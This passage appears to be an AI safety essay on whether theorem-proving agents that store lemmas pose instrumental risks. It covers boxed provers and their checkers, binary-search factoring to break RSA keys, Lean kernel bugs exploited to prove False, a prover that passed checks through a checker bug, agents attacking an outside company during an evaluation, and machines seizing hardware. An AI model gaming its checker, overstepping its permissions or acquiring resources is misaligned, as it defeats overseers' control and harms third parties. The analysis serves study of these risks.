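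The machine's goal is entirely mathematical, but this does not limit the means it can use. Let A be the set of plans open to the machine, and let P(a) be the chance that plan a leads to a proof. The machine picks the plan in A with the highest P(a). The goal determines P but does not restrict A. If A includes plans for seizing hardware, one of them may well have the highest P(a). If A contains only sequences of proof steps, the machine will choose one of those even if its goal is to seize the Earth.

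Minsky's machine need not give up even after a long search, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why. A single proof establishes that a statement is provable (a Σ₁ claim), but no list of failed attempts establishes that it is unprovable (a Π₁ claim), because there are infinitely many candidate proofs. Kang and Kim show that a prover with a fixed budget for each statement will wrongly give up on infinitely many provable statements, however good its guesses are. A prover without a budget that works through every possible proof will run forever if there is none to find. Minsky's machine therefore always has a use for more computing time until it finds a proof or a disproof, and it will never stop if its axioms cannot settle the question.

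Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 using far less than the resources of the Earth. This is a weak test of Minsky's idea, because his machine has no goal except the proof and can take hardware that nobody gave it.

The machine's plan to acquire more hardware does look rather poor, given how search scales. A trillion times as much hardware would take the toy prover's blind search only 12 steps deeper, while a single lemma removed three steps and required almost no extra resources. A machine that took this into account would start by looking for good lemmas. It would still have a reason to acquire hardware, because it could then prove more lemmas.

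### A prover that can only answer yes

The AI safety article *Relevant limited AI* describes an AI confined to a shielded box and allowed to output only proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple checker, whose exact code the AI does not know, outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof. If the AI cannot hack the checker, people can trust a 1 even if they don't trust the AI. According to the article, this might contain a very capable system, but the system probably wouldn't be much use, because nobody has proposed a plan for saving the world that needs only the knowledge of which theorems have proofs.

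Such a prover could accumulate lemmas inside its box, but people would never see them. If it answered 30,000 questions, about the number of theorems the Fermat agents proved, its answers would come to less than four kilobytes. A readable library gives people far more information, but it also gives the system far more ways to influence them, especially if the system chooses which lemmas to state. Two of the reassuring points in the argument therefore conflict, because people benefit from the library only if they can read it, and the tightest confinement prevents that.

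Even one-bit answers can matter outside mathematics. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* notes that the same design works for every problem in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether a number has a factor in a given range. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer. Suppose an RSA key depends on a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes, the smaller of which is below 2¹⁰²⁴. Someone could ask the AI whether there is a factor in the lower half of that range and, after a 0, ask about the upper half. Each round halves the range, so if the AI can find the factors and cooperates, at most 2,048 answers reveal the prime and break the key. A confined prover's effect on the world therefore depends heavily on who chooses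 its targets.

### Computing time and reviewers' time

Using a lemma leaves it available to others, but gathering and checking lemmas takes resources that others then can't use. In the assessment that Anthropic published with the Fermat proof, Claude reports that compiling the whole project from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory, or about 560 core-hours. Chen and colleagues describe delays that grow with sharing. When someone changes a file in an ordinary Lean project, Lean recompiles everything that depends on it, so large teams of agents end up waiting in a single queue to merge their work.

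Human attention is also a rival resource, because time spent reviewing one proposal can't be spent on another. In mid-2026, Mathlib's human reviewers had more than 2,600 open proposals to deal with. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 29,511 theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem would need about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

A proof file can also raise the limit at which Lean abandons a computation in that file. About 11,700 of the Fermat files set their own limits, some at 2,000 times Lean's default. Some files have no limit at all, whereas Mathlib has only five such lines. This is weak evidence that an agent is acquiring computing time for itself, because a higher limit lets Lean finish checking a slow proof but gives the agent no time to spend on anything else. Lean's developers do guard against deliberate abuse. Lean now has a kernel that by default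 rejects any number that would take more than 128 MB to store, so a hostile proof can't tie up a machine by making it construct enormous numbers.

As long as people set the prover's computing budget, accumulating lemmas takes no extra computing time from others. A prover with 1,000 core-hours uses the same 1,000 whether it spends them on lemmas or on the target. But the budget doesn't protect other users if the prover can raise it, and a prover that can store lemmas for later use gains more from raising it than one that can't. In the earlier example, 3 units of work on a general lemma saved 2 units on each later target, so with five such targets ahead, 3 extra units now would save 10 later.

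### Errors in a shared library

Many proofs can use the same lemma, so one mistake can affect many proofs. The kernel catches nearly all mistakes in the proofs themselves, so the mistakes that matter are in statements, definitions and the checker.

*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example of a misstated theorem, `primes_are_odd`. The informal claim is that every prime larger than 2 is odd, but the formal version assumes that p is a prime and that p equals 4. No prime equals 4, so anything follows from these contradictory assumptions, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. An attempt to use this theorem in a later proof will fail, because it would require a prime equal to 4. The mistake wastes time, but it can't make a false statement look proved.

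A mistaken definition does more damage. Suppose a library's definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The kernel will then accept a trivial proof of Euclid's theorem, since 2n + 1 is odd and larger than n. Every later theorem that relies on the definition is about the wrong set of numbers. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls a verified proof of such a theorem mathematically meaningless. Chen and colleagues warn that a statement that silently differs from its source contaminates every proof that imports it. They also cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to what their authors meant.

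The more statements a proof uses from a library, the more likely it is to be affected by mistakes of this kind. If 1% of a library's statements are wrong, independently of one another, a proof that relies on 100 statements from the library has a 63% chance of relying on at least one wrong one.

People can limit the damage without reading every lemma. On Prove2Me, a person has to confirm a project's target, its definitions and its main intermediate results one by one, while agents add other lemmas freely. This is enough to protect the target, because a lemma that the kernel has correctly accepted is true as written, even if its author meant something else, and true lemmas can't lead to a false conclusion.

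The Fermat project ended with a similar check. The build derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from the agents' version, so an odd definition along the way could not have weakened the result. This protects only the final theorem, and the project's documentation warns against citing the files' restricted versions of Ribet's theorem and others as if they were the general theorems.

The agents also reviewed one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about a particular case without computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof.

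All these safeguards assume that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you eventually reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of that report.

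Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a stored proof of `False` would reduce every later target to a single line. In the investment condition, q would be 1 and s would be nearly all the work of proving each target. The library's power, as defined earlier, would be close to 1, its maximum. The entry would improve the prover's prospects whatever the target, so it would meet Tarsney's standard for absolute convergence, which no true lemma does. A prover that keeps whatever raises its score therefore has a stronger incentive to keep a proof of `False` accepted through a checker error than to keep any theorem.

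This has happened on a small scale, though without a library. Older versions of Lean had a bug that let a tactic report success when the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on it. The prover presumably found the bug by trial and error. If so, withholding information about how the checker works, as *Relevant limited AI* proposes, is not a reliable defence.

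A second checker helps, since Kumar's bug did not affect nanoda, one of the two outside tools that Anthropic used on the Fermat proof. But Lean (2026) notes that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, which Kumar demonstrated using a bug in nanoda that has since been fixed. AI can also help find such errors before anyone relies on them. Lean (2026) credits adversarial testing with AI for finding three more kernel bugs, which the developers fixed in the September release.

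### Agents with a terminal

A pure proof searcher can only extend a proof, but many recent provers are language models that write whole Lean files, and Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. *The Equational Theories Project* mentions Lean programs that call other theorem provers and build Lean proofs from the results. A prover allowed to write any Lean file can therefore do more than one allowed only to take proof steps, unless people run the files on an isolated machine.

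Agents on Prove2Me need still broader permissions. Chen and colleagues ask contributors to bring an agent that can run commands in a terminal, because it has to communicate with the platform's server, which an ordinary web chatbot can't do. The largest stock of lemmas described so far for a single target therefore came from a setting that already lacked closure of actions. In the excerpts that Anthropic published, the Fermat agents used their freedom to query the platform, review statements and report progress. By contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, describes agents that attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation.

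Kang and Kim argue that proving theorems and attacking software follow the same procedure. A language model suggests candidates, a mechanical test checks each one, and the system keeps those that pass. In mathematics, the candidate is a proof and the kernel tests it. In an attack, the candidate is a program, and the test is whether it makes another system do something it should never do. Their account gives no reason to think that skill at mathematics makes an agent safe with a terminal.

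Kang and Kim also explain why tests alone cannot establish that a program is secure. One successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. The same applies to the claim that a confined prover has no way out. People can sometimes prove such a claim, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof moves the risk elsewhere instead of removing it entirely. For example, a proof about a simplified model of the prover's computer applies to the real one only if the real computer can do nothing the model leaves out.

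### Theorems that matter outside mathematics

Mathematical results have effects outside mathematics whenever people there rely on a mathematical fact, or on nobody having discovered one. Cryptography is the clearest case. Much internet encryption is secure only because certain problems seem to take too long to solve, and in most cases nobody has proved that they must. A faster method would be a mathematical result, but it would weaken every system that depends on the problem being hard.

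In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two results of this kind. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects any system in current use.

The HAWK attack is easier for other people to check than the AES result. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can run the HAWK attack code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. A Lean proof can help verify subtle speed-ups like the AES result, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem states the right claim. A misstated theorem could do real harm, because companies might rely on it to replace a sound cipher or keep a broken one.

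A more serious announcement followed in December. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement on OpenAI's website, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already told the US government. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat". Both companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

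The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. No lemma library is known to have contributed to the discoveries, so the announcement is evidence about the effects of mathematical results, not about accumulation. A system with access only to mathematics could have had the same effect once people read its output.

In this setting, two reassuring properties of lemmas become reasons for concern. Mathematical results are non-rival, so an attacker and a defender can both have the same one, and nobody can take it back after publication. A library is also useful to whoever holds it, including someone who steals it. Both companies have taken precautions that nobody takes with Mathlib, restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models.

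### Whether the habit would carry over

Even if accumulating lemmas is harmless, training an agent to do it could cause harm elsewhere, because the agent might also accumulate money or computing time when it got the chance.

There is little evidence on this. The closest example is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad recounts. They trained an agent in a game where it used keys to open chests, and it developed a goal of collecting keys for their own sake. In versions of the game with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys, like lemmas, are useful only for what they let you do, and the agent kept gathering them after it had stopped being useful to do so. But this habit carried over only to another version of the same game, and the agent was very simple.

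Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In new surroundings, it kept cutting trees as fast as it could and deforested the area. Trees, unlike lemmas, are rival, so the habit did damage. Again, though, the task stayed the same and only the surroundings changed.

Thorstad doubts that a language model with broad training would make such mistakes. Any current model can explain why collecting keys without opening the chests is pointless, and GPT-4o did so when Thorstad asked. This is weak evidence, because a model can explain why something is a mistake and still make it.

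A better reason for doubt is that most current provers have no habit of accumulation to carry over. The storing or practising is written into the program around the language model, so the model would not take the habit to another job. The concern applies mainly to agents that people might train on long series of related tasks, with a store that persists between tasks.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of one agent on the same series of theorems and deleting one copy's stored lemmas after each theorem. Both copies would then get an unrelated task, such as editing documents, and draw on a limited pool of computing time shared with other users. If the copy that kept its lemmas reserved much more time than it needed, and the other did not, the habit of accumulating would have spread to a resource that other users need. If it only wrote more reusable notes, the habit would have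 carried over without obvious harm.

### How much the library itself adds

People who think accumulation is harmless can fairly reply that the library did not create most of these problems. If two provers had the same tools, users and budget, and only one kept its lemmas, both could still misuse a terminal, exploit a faulty checker or find a weakness in a cipher. On this view, people should worry about which actions they allow a prover and which targets they give it, not about what it stores. The library may even make the prover easier to supervise, because people can read the library and delete parts of it, which is much harder with skill stored in a network's weights.

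The case that accumulation can be harmful is strongest where lemmas are most useful. A library's power depends on which targets one counts. Its builders count the ones they want, but a general lemma also helps with targets they would never choose. Suppose a thief needs a theorem that would take ten years to prove without the library and one year with it. The library doesn't change what is provable, but it lets the theft happen nine years sooner. Its builders can't easily leave out the dangerous lemmas either, because it is hard to tell what people will use a general lemma for.

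The opposing case also concerns an agent's reasons for accumulating. LEGO-Prover is programmed to store lemmas, so it stores nothing else. An agent that gathers lemmas because they are useful has the same reason to gather anything else useful, including computing time. In a closed domain, it would behave well because it could gather only lemmas, so years of safe operation there would be poor evidence of what it would do with access to a terminal. This concern applies only to agents that satisfy premise 4, and neither the Fermat run nor any of the other provers has yet given clear evidence of such an agent.
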